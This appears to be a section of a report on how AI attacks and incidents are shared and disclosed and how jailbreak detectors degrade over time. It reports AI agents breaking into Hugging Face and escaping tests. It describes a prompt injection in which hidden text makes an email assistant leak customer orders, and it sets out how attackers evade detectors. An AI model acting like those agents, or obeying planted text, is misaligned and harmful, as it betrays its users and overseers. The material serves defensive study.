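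## How incidents and flaws are reported, shared and published

Once the kettle shop's analyst has saved the stranger's email and the assistant's log, the analyst can share them with other shops that use the same assistant and face the same attackers. Those shops could then search their inboxes for similar emails. The analyst can also disclose the flaw to the company that makes the assistant, which can repair it. The email and log could help the company find out how white text in a price list triggered a message to an outside address.

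In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Incident reporting usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a fixed time after the event. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. Several newer schemes combine all three, which makes them more ambitious and makes companies harder to recruit.

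### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing

MITRE launched an exchange called AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. MITRE (2024) describes it as a fast, protected way to share information about attacks on AI systems and accidents involving them. It came out of the same project that expanded ATLAS, and it built on two years of informal sharing among ATLAS users.

Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, but only a community of "trusted contributors" receives the records. MITRE considers organisations for membership after they have submitted an incident. This gives companies a reason to report, since they may learn about other companies' incidents in return. But MITRE does not promise to admit everyone who reports, and its announcement mentions no duty to keep reporting after joining.

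Members receive anonymised data, but MITRE doesn't explain how it anonymises a record. Deleting the company's name isn't always enough. The stranger's email to the kettle shop, for example, mentions products and prices that might identify the shop to anyone in the trade. MITRE could also remove the email's text, but then other members couldn't search their inboxes for it. An exchange that hides its contributors thoroughly is therefore better for teaching members about a method than for helping them find a particular attacker.

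*Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) lists faster incident sharing among the project's four aims for 2025. The incident records stay within the group, so outside researchers can't use them to work out how often attacks occur.

### The SAFE proposal

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later the chipmaker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to develop and share security tools. Its members drafted a plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). On 4 August the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, asked for public comments on the plan. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the drafters included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face.

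Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the draft's main rules. Members would have to report an incident if an AI system accessed or exploited somebody else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised. This would apply regardless of intent, so a company could explain that its agent believed it was in a simulation, but it would still have to report the incident.

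The draft also sets deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive supplies the one for customers, and the others come from Axios.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
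| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

If the maker of the kettle shop's assistant were a member and discovered the leak on a Monday morning, it would have until Thursday to tell the shop and until Friday to report to SAFE. It would also have to preserve the evidence, which under the draft includes prompts, the agent's use of tools, its permissions and any credentials involved. As the overpriced kettle example showed, different parties often hold the assistant's log and the bill, so a duty to preserve the agent's records would remove one common obstacle to an investigation.

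SAFE's rules define an incident by what the AI system did, whether or not anyone attacked it. The theft of the customer orders would count, and so would an agent leaving its test environment on its own. A jailbreak that only produced a forbidden essay would probably not count, because the model would not have entered anyone's system or revealed anyone's secrets. Anyone using SAFE's reports to count attacks on AI would first have to separate systems that were manipulated from those that misbehaved without being attacked.

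Members would also report certain near misses. If the assistant had drafted the email with the customer orders and the owner had refused to send it, nobody outside the shop would normally hear about it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine, in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that near misses would be the most valuable part of the exchange, because a breach makes the news but an agent that tests a boundary and fails remains invisible.

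Deciding what counts as a near miss is difficult. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have resulted in harm but did not, and adds that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A broad reading of the near-miss definition includes every planted instruction that an email assistant reads and ignores. A large provider could send thousands of such reports a day, and analysts would struggle to find the few worth studying. A narrow definition would reduce the volume, but two companies might set different thresholds, which would make their counts impossible to compare.

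SAFE's staff would look for failures that recur across incidents and would recommend defences. The Linux Foundation says the staff might also publish detection rules, reusable tests and model configurations. No single company would control the findings, and government agencies could take part only as observers.

### Who has joined, and what exists so far

The alliance has more than 100 members, including Microsoft, Adobe and Dell, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have not joined. This is a serious gap because these companies run some of the most widely used models and hold the logs of attacks on them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which has the most direct evidence about that incident but, as a non-member, would have no duty to report another.

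Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do cooperate on security elsewhere. All three support Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, which coordinates repairs to important open-source software, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. Akrites deals with flaws in other people's programs, whereas SAFE would ask the companies to describe failures of their own products.

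The Linux Foundation took over the alliance from Nvidia in September, which may reassure companies that did not want to send reports to an organisation led by a supplier or competitor. At a conference in October, someone asked Nvidia's Mark Weatherford whether the alliance was more than a symbolic gesture. He replied that its success depended on its participants and that hundreds of other companies were waiting for approval.

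SAFE still appears to be a proposal. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* dates the alliance's next major product to 1 December, but that was a set of tools for testing models, unrelated to incident reports.

### The plan for an American sharing centre

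The US government proposed an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would lead the center, which would serve the same purpose for AI as existing centers do for banks and hospitals.

The existing information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) were not convinced that AI needed its own. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology companies' centre, IT-ISAC, proposes using the existing centres instead. This has some merit, since a bank whose chatbot leaks account details already has a centre to report to and could lose time choosing between two. But the prompt injection that caused the leak might also work against a hospital's chatbot, and the hospital belongs to a different centre. An AI-ISAC would be most useful for passing on attacks that affect the same model in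 several industries.

Just over six months after the announcement, officials were still discussing the design. Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, called the plan a "pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He also wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had. The centre does not appear to have opened since.

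The government did open an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in July 2026, but it is separate from the AI-ISAC, despite the similar name. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported that the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, is a joint project of DHS, the Treasury and the Pentagon. AI models can now find flaws in ordinary software, such as web servers, much faster than people can repair them. Gold Eagle's staff check these flaws, remove duplicates and decide which to fix first. They do not collect reports of attacks on AI systems.

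CISA has offered a voluntary way to report AI incidents since January 2025, when it released a playbook for companies that work with it. The playbook explains how to report an incident or flaw, what protection the information has and what CISA will do with it (CISA, 2025). But the agency's role in AI policy has become less certain. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussions of the president's new AI task force, and that experts thought the task force could have trouble working with the operators of essential services without CISA.

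That task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, the government was still working out what companies should report and how to encourage them to do so.

### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The large developers set up their own exchange sooner. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced models (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a congressional committee in June 2026 that the exchange was in place. He listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

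The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three categories of information that members can share. The first is flaws that weaken a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks. The second is threats, such as indicators of attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model. The third is worrying capabilities that members find in their own models, such as the ability to help with biological weapons, so not everything in the exchange concerns attacks.

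At least one type of attack, unauthorized distillation, has led the companies to use the Forum. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but a competitor can also do it without permission by asking a rival's model millions of questions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI confirmed in April 2026 that it was sharing information about such attempts through the Forum. The article attributes Google's and Anthropic's participation to unnamed people familiar with the matter, and both companies declined to comment.

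Rivals had unusually good reasons to cooperate on distillation, since each loses money if a competitor copies its model and none has to admit to an embarrassing failure. They have less reason to share jailbreaks, because a developer that shares one also tells its rivals how its safeguards failed. The distillation work is therefore weak evidence that members share jailbreaks just as freely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), part of its assessment of AI companies, calls the agreement "narrowly scoped".

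### Why companies hold back

Reporting an incident can bring legal trouble. A company that admits its assistant leaked customer data gives evidence to customers' lawyers and regulators, and competitors who exchange information may worry about antitrust law. An older US council protected participants from some of these risks, but the government's replacement omits that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's sharing centre, said industry leaders had relied on the protection to speak candidly.

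The main American law on sharing, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that monitor their systems in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. Congress has kept it in force through short extensions. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described one that ran until 30 January 2026 and a proposed one until the end of September, and urged a long-term renewal. In mid-November, CNA reported that the law would expire the following month. A company's lawyers can hardly recommend a permanent sharing arrangement if the law protecting it may lapse within weeks.

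Companies also worry about their reputations and their products. On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the decision and described its trigger as a narrow jailbreak, not a universal one. The company restored access on 30 June. A developer that has seen a rival lose its newest products for more than two weeks over a disputed jailbreak may hesitate to report one of its own. Hersman argues that the government and Anthropic lacked shared facts and had to improvise the rules, and she wants more regular contact between them.

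Customer confidentiality is a separate obstacle to sharing. The most useful evidence about an attack on an assistant is the full text the assistant read, which may include a customer's contracts, health details or passwords. A provider willing to share that text may have no right to do so. It could delete the private parts first, but in an indirect injection the attacker's words are mixed in with them, so somebody would have to read the whole text to separate the two.

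Each company would prefer to receive reports without writing any, because the company that reports does the work and bears the embarrassment while others get most of the benefit. Weatherford acknowledged this when he said that some members would always ask whether sharing was best for their own company.

The exchanges respond to these problems in different ways.

| Reason to hold back | MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | SAFE, as drafted | The Forum's exchange |
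|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | No legal shield in the launch announcement | No formal safe harbour | Members' lawyers helped to define what to share |
| Reputation | Anonymised records | Confidential first report, with a public one to follow when appropriate | Agreement among the member companies |
| Customer confidentiality | Anonymised records | Existing laws and contracts still apply | A limited list of subjects |
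| Free riding | An organisation that submits may gain access | Members agree to report | All members signed, but sharing is voluntary |

SAFE's drafters were inspired by a NASA system that has let pilots and other aviation staff report mistakes confidentially since 1976. *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a newsletter from the AI company TinyFish, points out that SAFE's comparison omits two of the system's protections: NASA removes reporters' names, and reporters receive immunity from some of the aviation regulator's penalties. TinyFish credits these protections for the more than one million reports the system has received. SAFE's drafters cannot grant immunity because they have no backing from a regulator.

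Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder, since it can log everything the agent does. Such a log can only partly replace frank testimony from the people involved. It can show that the kettle shop's assistant sent the orders, but not that an engineer had warned about the danger a month earlier. Another Nvidia executive, Julien Soriano, told Axios that the proposal had met "very little pushback", but the most important developers had not joined the alliance he was speaking about.

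### What developers publish about attacks on their models

Some developers also publish accounts of misuse and attacks they detect. The Future of Life Institute lists seven such reports by OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025, one to four months apart. Judging by their titles, they mainly concern people who used OpenAI's models for propaganda or hacking. Counting these reports therefore gives little information about how often AI systems are themselves attacked.

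Two reports from 2026 describe attacks on models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, an average of nearly 700 per account. A single account could look like a busy customer, so Anthropic had to link many accounts to see the campaign.

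OpenAI followed in September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The attackers wanted the private notes a model produces while working through a problem, which OpenAI withholds from users. They manipulated conversations with the model to obtain these notes and did not break into any database. The report sets out what OpenAI observed, whom it suspects, why it considers the attack important and how it responded. The earliest activity OpenAI saw was in the first week of July, about twelve weeks before publication.

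Developers choose which cases to publish, when to publish them and what to count. They have the necessary logs, but they also have reasons to favour some cases over others. A campaign they stopped reflects better on them than one they missed, and Anthropic used its report to call on policymakers to act. Its figure of 16 million exchanges also depends on its own judgement of which accounts belonged to the three companies. Reports like these are good evidence that a type of attack exists, and sometimes of how it works, but an increase in reports from one year to the next doesn't necessarily mean that attacks increased.

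Other records can provide a partial check. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which named Anthropic's three suspects as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies may have relied partly on the American developers' records, in which case the two accounts are not independent. They also reported that the companies spread their requests across several providers to avoid detection at any one of them. If so, each developer sees only a fragment of a campaign, which is a strong argument for exchanging records.

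Publication can also come late. CNA reports that OpenAI and other developers took weeks or months to disclose several incidents in which agents escaped from tests, and disclosed some only after independent researchers had found them. Sorting incidents by publication date would put these in the wrong month.

### How coordinated disclosure works

An outsider who finds a flaw in conventional software usually follows a procedure called coordinated disclosure. Suppose a researcher discovers that the program behind the kettle shop's website lets any visitor read its files. She privately sends the program's maker the steps to reproduce the problem and the version she tested. Other shops use the same program, so publishing the flaw immediately would expose them before they could protect themselves.

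Someone who finds a flaw but can't reach the maker, or finds that several makers share the faulty code, can ask a coordinator to step in. The coordinator can contact all the makers and keep them to one timetable. CISA runs a programme for this, and its main tool is VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle uses the same platform to publish the flaws it handles.

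The maker tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is and agrees on a publication date with the researcher. It then writes a patch and obtains a CVE number. On the agreed day, it releases the patch with a notice listing the CVE number and the affected versions, and the researcher can publish her own account. Agreeing on a date protects shops from an early announcement and prevents the maker from postponing the repair forever.

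The steps for reporting and publishing a flaw assume that two people can reproduce it, that one maker or a known group of makers is responsible, that a patch will remove it, and that users can tell whether they have the patched version. All of these assumptions may fail for a jailbreak, though they usually hold for an unsafe file-reading function.

### Where the procedure breaks down for models

The lack of a definite patch causes the most trouble. After a developer has blocked one wording of a jailbreak and retrained its model, other wordings may still work, so the problem has no clear end date. Krell argues that when an agent misuses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. Publishing at a fixed 90-day deadline would then sometimes release a working attack, while promising to wait for a complete repair could keep it secret for good. 0DIN's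 rule for publishing flaws in models leans towards waiting.

A jailbreak also often works on models from several companies. The researcher who finds it may not know which ones, since testing every model would take time and money and could break some companies' terms of use. If she tells only one developer, customers of the others remain exposed. If she tells them all, the most cautious company may ask her to wait months before publishing, even though the fastest has already changed its product. Developers that let people download a model can release a safer version, but they can't withdraw the copies already on other people's computers.

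Even the first step, reproducing the flaw, is uncertain because a model's output varies between runs. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has an independent 10% chance of working. A developer that tries it ten times has a 35% chance (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) of seeing no success, and might then close the report as impossible to reproduce. It would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the jailbreak work at least once. A useful report therefore has to give the number of attempts and successes, along with the exact model and settings.

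It is also debatable whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. The argument for is that the developer built a safeguard, told people about it and may have relied on it when deciding to release the model, so someone who can reliably get past it has defeated a security measure in the ordinary sense. The argument against is that the user has only made a text generator produce text. Nobody has entered a computer without permission, and the information may already be available in a library.

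Whether a jailbreak counts as a security flaw probably depends on what it makes possible. A rude limerick from a homework helper is a quality problem, while usable instructions for a weapon are a security problem even if no computer was harmed. Indirect prompt injection is more clearly a security flaw because a third party takes control of something that belongs to the user. The white text in the price list let a stranger use the shop's email account, which the owner would call a security flaw even if the assistant's maker did not.

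The choice of word has practical effects. Security scans left out Ray's open interface, for example, because people could not agree whether it was a flaw. In the dispute over Mythos 5, the government and Anthropic disagreed about how much one jailbreak mattered and had no agreed scale for settling the question.

### Three proposals for reporting flaws in AI

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose three changes to how outsiders report flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect researchers legally. Better infrastructure would distribute each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

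A standard report form would help most by making flaws easier to reproduce. A developer who is told only that "this prompt works" has to guess the model, the settings and the number of attempts, but a form can require all three. The form would also make reports easier to sort and compare, as 0DIN's fixed tests do for jailbreaks. The rules of engagement would tell researchers how far they may go, for example whether they may read a stranger's data to prove that it is accessible.

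A researcher who tests a model for jailbreaks may be violating its terms of use, and could lose her account or be sued. Broad programmes with a legal safe harbour address this risk through a promise from the company not to punish her if she acts in good faith. Such a promise would not protect the company itself from its regulators or customers, and SAFE lacks that protection.

A broad scope would also let people report problems that bounty programmes exclude. However, it would bring in more weak or repeated reports, and a developer would need staff to sort them. The developer could limit costs by accepting reports of every type of flaw but paying for only some, because a researcher who wants a problem fixed may not need a reward.

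The third proposal, a shared distribution system, addresses jailbreaks that work on more than one company's models. A researcher could write one report, and a coordinator would find the affected developers. VINCE and Gold Eagle already do similar work for conventional software, and the Forum's exchange could pass a jailbreak report among its six members. But a researcher outside those companies has no obvious way to submit a report to the exchange, and developers outside the Forum would not receive it.

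Sharing reports more widely also makes it more likely that someone will leak a jailbreak before it is fixed, and some jailbreaks may take a long time to fix. A coordinator could reduce this risk by sending a description first, and the exact prompt only to developers that confirm their models are affected. Even with all three changes, someone would still have to decide when to publish a flaw that has no patch.

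### CVE numbers and flaws in AI

MITRE runs the CVE list for CISA. Administrators use an entry to see which versions of a product are faulty, so how useful it is for an AI system depends on which part of the system is at fault.

The server software is the easy case, because programs such as Ollama have numbered versions that an administrator can check and replace.

The application around the model is usually suitable too. Suppose the kettle shop's assistant treats text from an attachment as if the owner had approved it. This is a mistake in a particular program, and its maker can fix it by having the program ask for approval in a separate window. The model may still be as easy to fool, but the attack would no longer cause the orders to be sent. The maker could accurately list one version as affected and the next as fixed.

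The CVE system is poorly suited to flaws in a model's own behaviour. A developer can change a hosted model without giving customers a new version number, and every version may have the flaw to some degree. One number for "ignores its safety training during role-play" would apply to most models for years and would not help an administrator decide what to install. A separate number for every wording would add too many entries to the list. Sundar wrote in 2025 that MITRE planned to work with AI groups in the CVE programme and in its sister project, which classifies types of software weakness, to produce flaw reports that others could verify and reproduce. Without a repeatable test, it is hard to establish what an entry in either project refers to.

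Coding agents are a harder case because they combine all three parts. These programs read a software project, change its code and run commands, often with access to the project's passwords. In 2026, prompt-injection flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, GitHub and Google reportedly received bounties but no CVE numbers.

If those reports are right, the companies paid bounties for the flaws but left them out of the public CVE list. These decisions are compatible, because a bounty is a reward for the person who found the flaw, while the purpose of a CVE number is to inform users. If a coding agent runs entirely on its maker's servers, the maker can fix it for everyone at once without customers installing anything, so a CVE number would serve mainly as a record.

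The omission matters more if customers run a copy of the agent themselves. Many companies stay on a set version of each tool so that an unexpected update can't break their work. They rely on scanners to warn them about unsafe versions, and the scanners do this by checking installed versions against published CVE entries. If a flaw has no entry, a company could keep running the vulnerable agent for months after its maker released a fix, while the company's security report showed no known flaws.

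## Turning attack records into detectors, and how quickly the detectors go out of date

When a flaw has no patch, the operator of an AI system can still use a detector, a program that checks each prompt, and sometimes the model's answer, and blocks or reports anything that looks like an attack. Developers build detectors from records of earlier attacks, so a detector tends to become less accurate as attackers change their methods. Researchers call this change in the attacks "drift".

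### From a report to a released rule

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco turns new attacks into protection for its customers. All six researchers work for the company.

Each night, Cisco's software collects the past day's research papers, security blogs and entries in vulnerability databases. It removes duplicates and gives each report a priority score from 0 to 5:

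P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M is the priority of the affected models, S is the credibility of the source, and E is the ease of carrying out the attack. Preprints get a low credibility score because nobody has peer-reviewed them. An attack rated 2 for credibility and 5 for everything else would still score (5 + 2.5 + 2 + 2.5) / 3 = 4, so a dangerous technique from an unreviewed paper can come near the top of the list.

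For reports that score highly enough, a language model drafts a summary. An analyst checks it against the original and decides whether a signature would work. If a report described the fake conversation that a stranger hid in the kettle shop's price list, the analyst could write a rule in YARA, a tool originally made to identify malicious software. YARA rules can combine several patterns, so this one might require both a heading that imitates a chat log and an instruction to send something to an outside address. An ordinary email that quotes a chat would then not trigger the rule.

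Staff first run the rule on Cisco's stored prompts and look at what it flags that the old rules did not. They repeat the test with the complete detector in a trial environment, then release the rule to customers gradually.

A reworded attack may get past a signature, so Cisco also trains detection models, which can recognise wording they have not seen before. Its software produces enough training examples by applying the new technique to a stock of harmful requests.

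Releasing a retrained model takes days to weeks, because retraining can change how it classifies prompts unrelated to the new attack. Staff first run the model in "shadow mode", where it classifies prompts but blocks nothing, and compare its results with the current version's. They keep the old version available in case they need to switch back.

Training examples also need accurate labels. A training set that wrongly labels one harmless prompt in a hundred as an attack is too inaccurate if customers will tolerate a false alarm on only one in a thousand. Cisco combines labels from several language models, signatures and people, and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers.

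Swanda and colleagues say that customer use has confirmed the system's effectiveness, but they give no detection rates and don't say how long it typically takes to turn a report into a signature. Their paper is a useful description of the work, but it doesn't show how well the work succeeds.

### A million prompts a day

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a service that receives a million prompts a day would get about 1,000 false alarms daily. Checking them at one minute each would take an analyst almost 17 hours.

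The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. The table assumes a detector that catches 99.7% of attacks.

| Attacks per million prompts | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 997 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,970 | 990 | 91% |

With 1,000 attacks a day and a false positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, there would be almost 10,000 false alarms a day, and only 9% of alarms would be real. An operator that automatically blocked every flagged prompt would save analysts' time but refuse the harmless requests behind the false alarms.

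Operators can also misjudge the false positive rate. A detector usually gives each prompt a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a prompt counts as an attack. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used a tidy collection of written instructions to set thresholds that should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts. When they applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real chatbot users, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on which model it was protecting.

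Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but the detector then missed more attacks. On one model, its average detection rate across twelve types of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. A published detection rate therefore means little unless readers also know the false positive rate and which harmless prompts the researchers used to measure it.

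### Measuring drift with prompts from 2023

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how a detector's performance changes over time. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, the website where visitors voted on jailbreaks. The researchers used votes from 188 archived copies of the site to simulate what people might have typed. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random. On average, half of the draws favoured prompts with the most net votes, to imitate novices who pick something well known. The others favoured prompts that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. No prompt could appear before the day the researchers judged it had gone viral.

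The other 900 or so come from Shen and colleagues' forum collection. Piet and colleagues wanted universal jailbreaks, which work with almost any harmful request, so they relabelled this collection and rejected many of its prompts, mostly role-play stories that suited only one request. Most of the jailbreaks they kept came without a request, so they added a different one to each. The harmless prompts are from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

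The researchers trained a small language model to recognise jailbreaks from the first month of data and tested it on the following months without changing it. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The average for the whole test period was 4.2%, give or take 2 percentage points across training runs with different random settings, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

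Even the 5.5% may be too optimistic for a real service. The 76 JailbreakChat prompts appear about 40 times each on average, with different requests attached, so a detector trained on some copies will often be tested on others. Almost all the jailbreaks also come from different sources than the harmless prompts, so a detector might learn to recognise the source rather than the attack.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 18 collections of prompts. Many held only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector could often separate the two by recognising which collection a prompt came from. On new examples from the same collections, one detector scored 0.996 for ranking attacks above harmless prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Fomin left a whole collection out of training and tested the detector on it, the score fell to 0.912. A separate program identified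 which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

To counter drift, Piet and colleagues retrained their detector each week on its own labels, because having people label the prompts would be far too expensive for a large service. At the end of each week, the detector classified all the prompts it had received. The researchers treated these labels as correct, added the labelled prompts to the training data and trained a new version for the following week.

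At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks without retraining and 0.3% when retrained this way. Retraining with weekly human labels also gave 0.3%, but this method used human labels from only the first month.

Retraining a detector on prompts it has labelled itself works if attacks change gradually. Suppose the detector was trained on a jailbreak that tells a homework helper to play a pirate who follows no rules. Next month, somebody replaces the pirate with a robot. The detector still flags the prompt because of the part about having no rules, and retraining on that prompt links the robot to attacks too. If a later version keeps the robot but drops the phrase about rules, the retrained detector has a good chance of catching it, while the original might miss it.

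A completely new attack contains nothing the detector recognises, so the detector labels it harmless. Retraining on that label then teaches the next version that such prompts are harmless. Repeating this every week could make the mistake harder to correct.

Self-labelling also needs a good start. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Missed with the detector's own labels | Missed with human labels | Missed without retraining |
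|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| One week | Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

With one week of labelled data and monthly retraining, self-labelling was hardly better than never retraining. To save computing time, the researchers also tried retraining on only the half of the data the detector was least sure about. This detector missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by the detector they never retrained. A detector probably mislabels the prompts it is least sure about most often, so training on them alone raises the share of wrong labels in the training data.

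### Testing what a prompt unlocks

Piet and colleagues designed a second method, active monitoring, for attacks unlike any in the training data. It relies on the fact that a universal jailbreak, however strange its wording, makes a model answer many different harmful requests.

The monitor tests only prompts whose answers a separate filter flags as harmful, because testing every prompt would cost too much. A language model first separates the suspected jailbreak from the request attached to it. The monitor then replaces that request in turn with ten others that the test model normally refuses, each about a different type of harm. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

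The requests cover different types of harm because some prompts produce only one type. A long story written to obtain violent content may keep producing violence whatever request the monitor inserts. All ten answers would then be harmful, but only in that one way, so the monitor would not count the story as a universal jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks but much better on two kinds of attack missing from the dataset, both from programs that generate jailbreaks automatically. The table counts only attacks that produced a harmful answer.

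| Attack program | Found by active monitoring | Found by the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG, which adds a string of apparent nonsense to a request | 79% | 14% |

The monitor can't prevent the first harmful answer, because its test starts from that answer. It also raises too many false alarms to label training data without human checks. When the researchers used it to correct the retrained detector automatically, detection rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, but the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. On a service that receives a million prompts a day, 1,000 of them jailbreaks, this would catch one more jailbreak a day and add about 1,000 false alarms. It is more sensible to give the monitor's findings to analysts, who could add confirmed attacks to the training data.

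*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for new types of attack by examining several prompts together. The method measures how unusual each prompt would be for every known type of attack, averages the results over the last ten prompts, and finds the known type that fits best. If even that type fits badly three times in a row, the method raises an alarm and stricter checks apply to everything that follows. This version detected 46% of unfamiliar attack types, and another that keeps information from the whole stream detected 65%. Added to existing detectors, the two versions caught a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would have succeeded. But the test streams consisted of attacks, so an operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, which is difficult if the attack is new.

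### What has changed since 2023

JailbreaksOverTime is old for a study of current attacks. It covers only universal jailbreaks that fit in a single message, so it leaves out attacks spread over a conversation and instructions hidden in web pages. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to avoid it. Attackers who did know could change their prompts much faster than the votes on JailbreakChat suggest.

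*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a detector that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, put into service on 30 March 2026. By June, the company had found 15 new kinds of threat that required an update. The paper reports F1 scores for six of them. The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 100. The original version scored between 22 and 84 on these six.

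Sangfor selected threats that its detector had handled badly, so these scores don't measure an average decline. Three of the six threats are new subjects, such as help with gambling, rather than new ways of attacking a model. The results do show that an outdated detector can both miss harmful prompts and flag harmless ones. Sangfor's detector caught only 43% of harmful prompts about gambling. On a new style of role-play, it caught 97% of harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of harmless ones, apparently because it treated the style itself as a sign of harm.

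Sangfor now uses language models to generate and check training examples for each new threat. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours with the old manual process. After the updates, the detector scored at least 96 on all six threats. The automated system handled 14 of the 15 threats, but staff took over after it failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data. Unlike the self-labelling detector, Sangfor's system needs a person to confirm each new threat before retraining. The researchers keep this step partly to make it harder for an attacker to feed the system false examples.

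A detector can also go out of date when attacks stay the same. Some detectors read the numbers inside a language model as it processes a prompt, and an update to the model changes those numbers. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested such detectors in 18 comparisons of public models before and after an update. They left each detector unchanged, including its threshold, which was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. This false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

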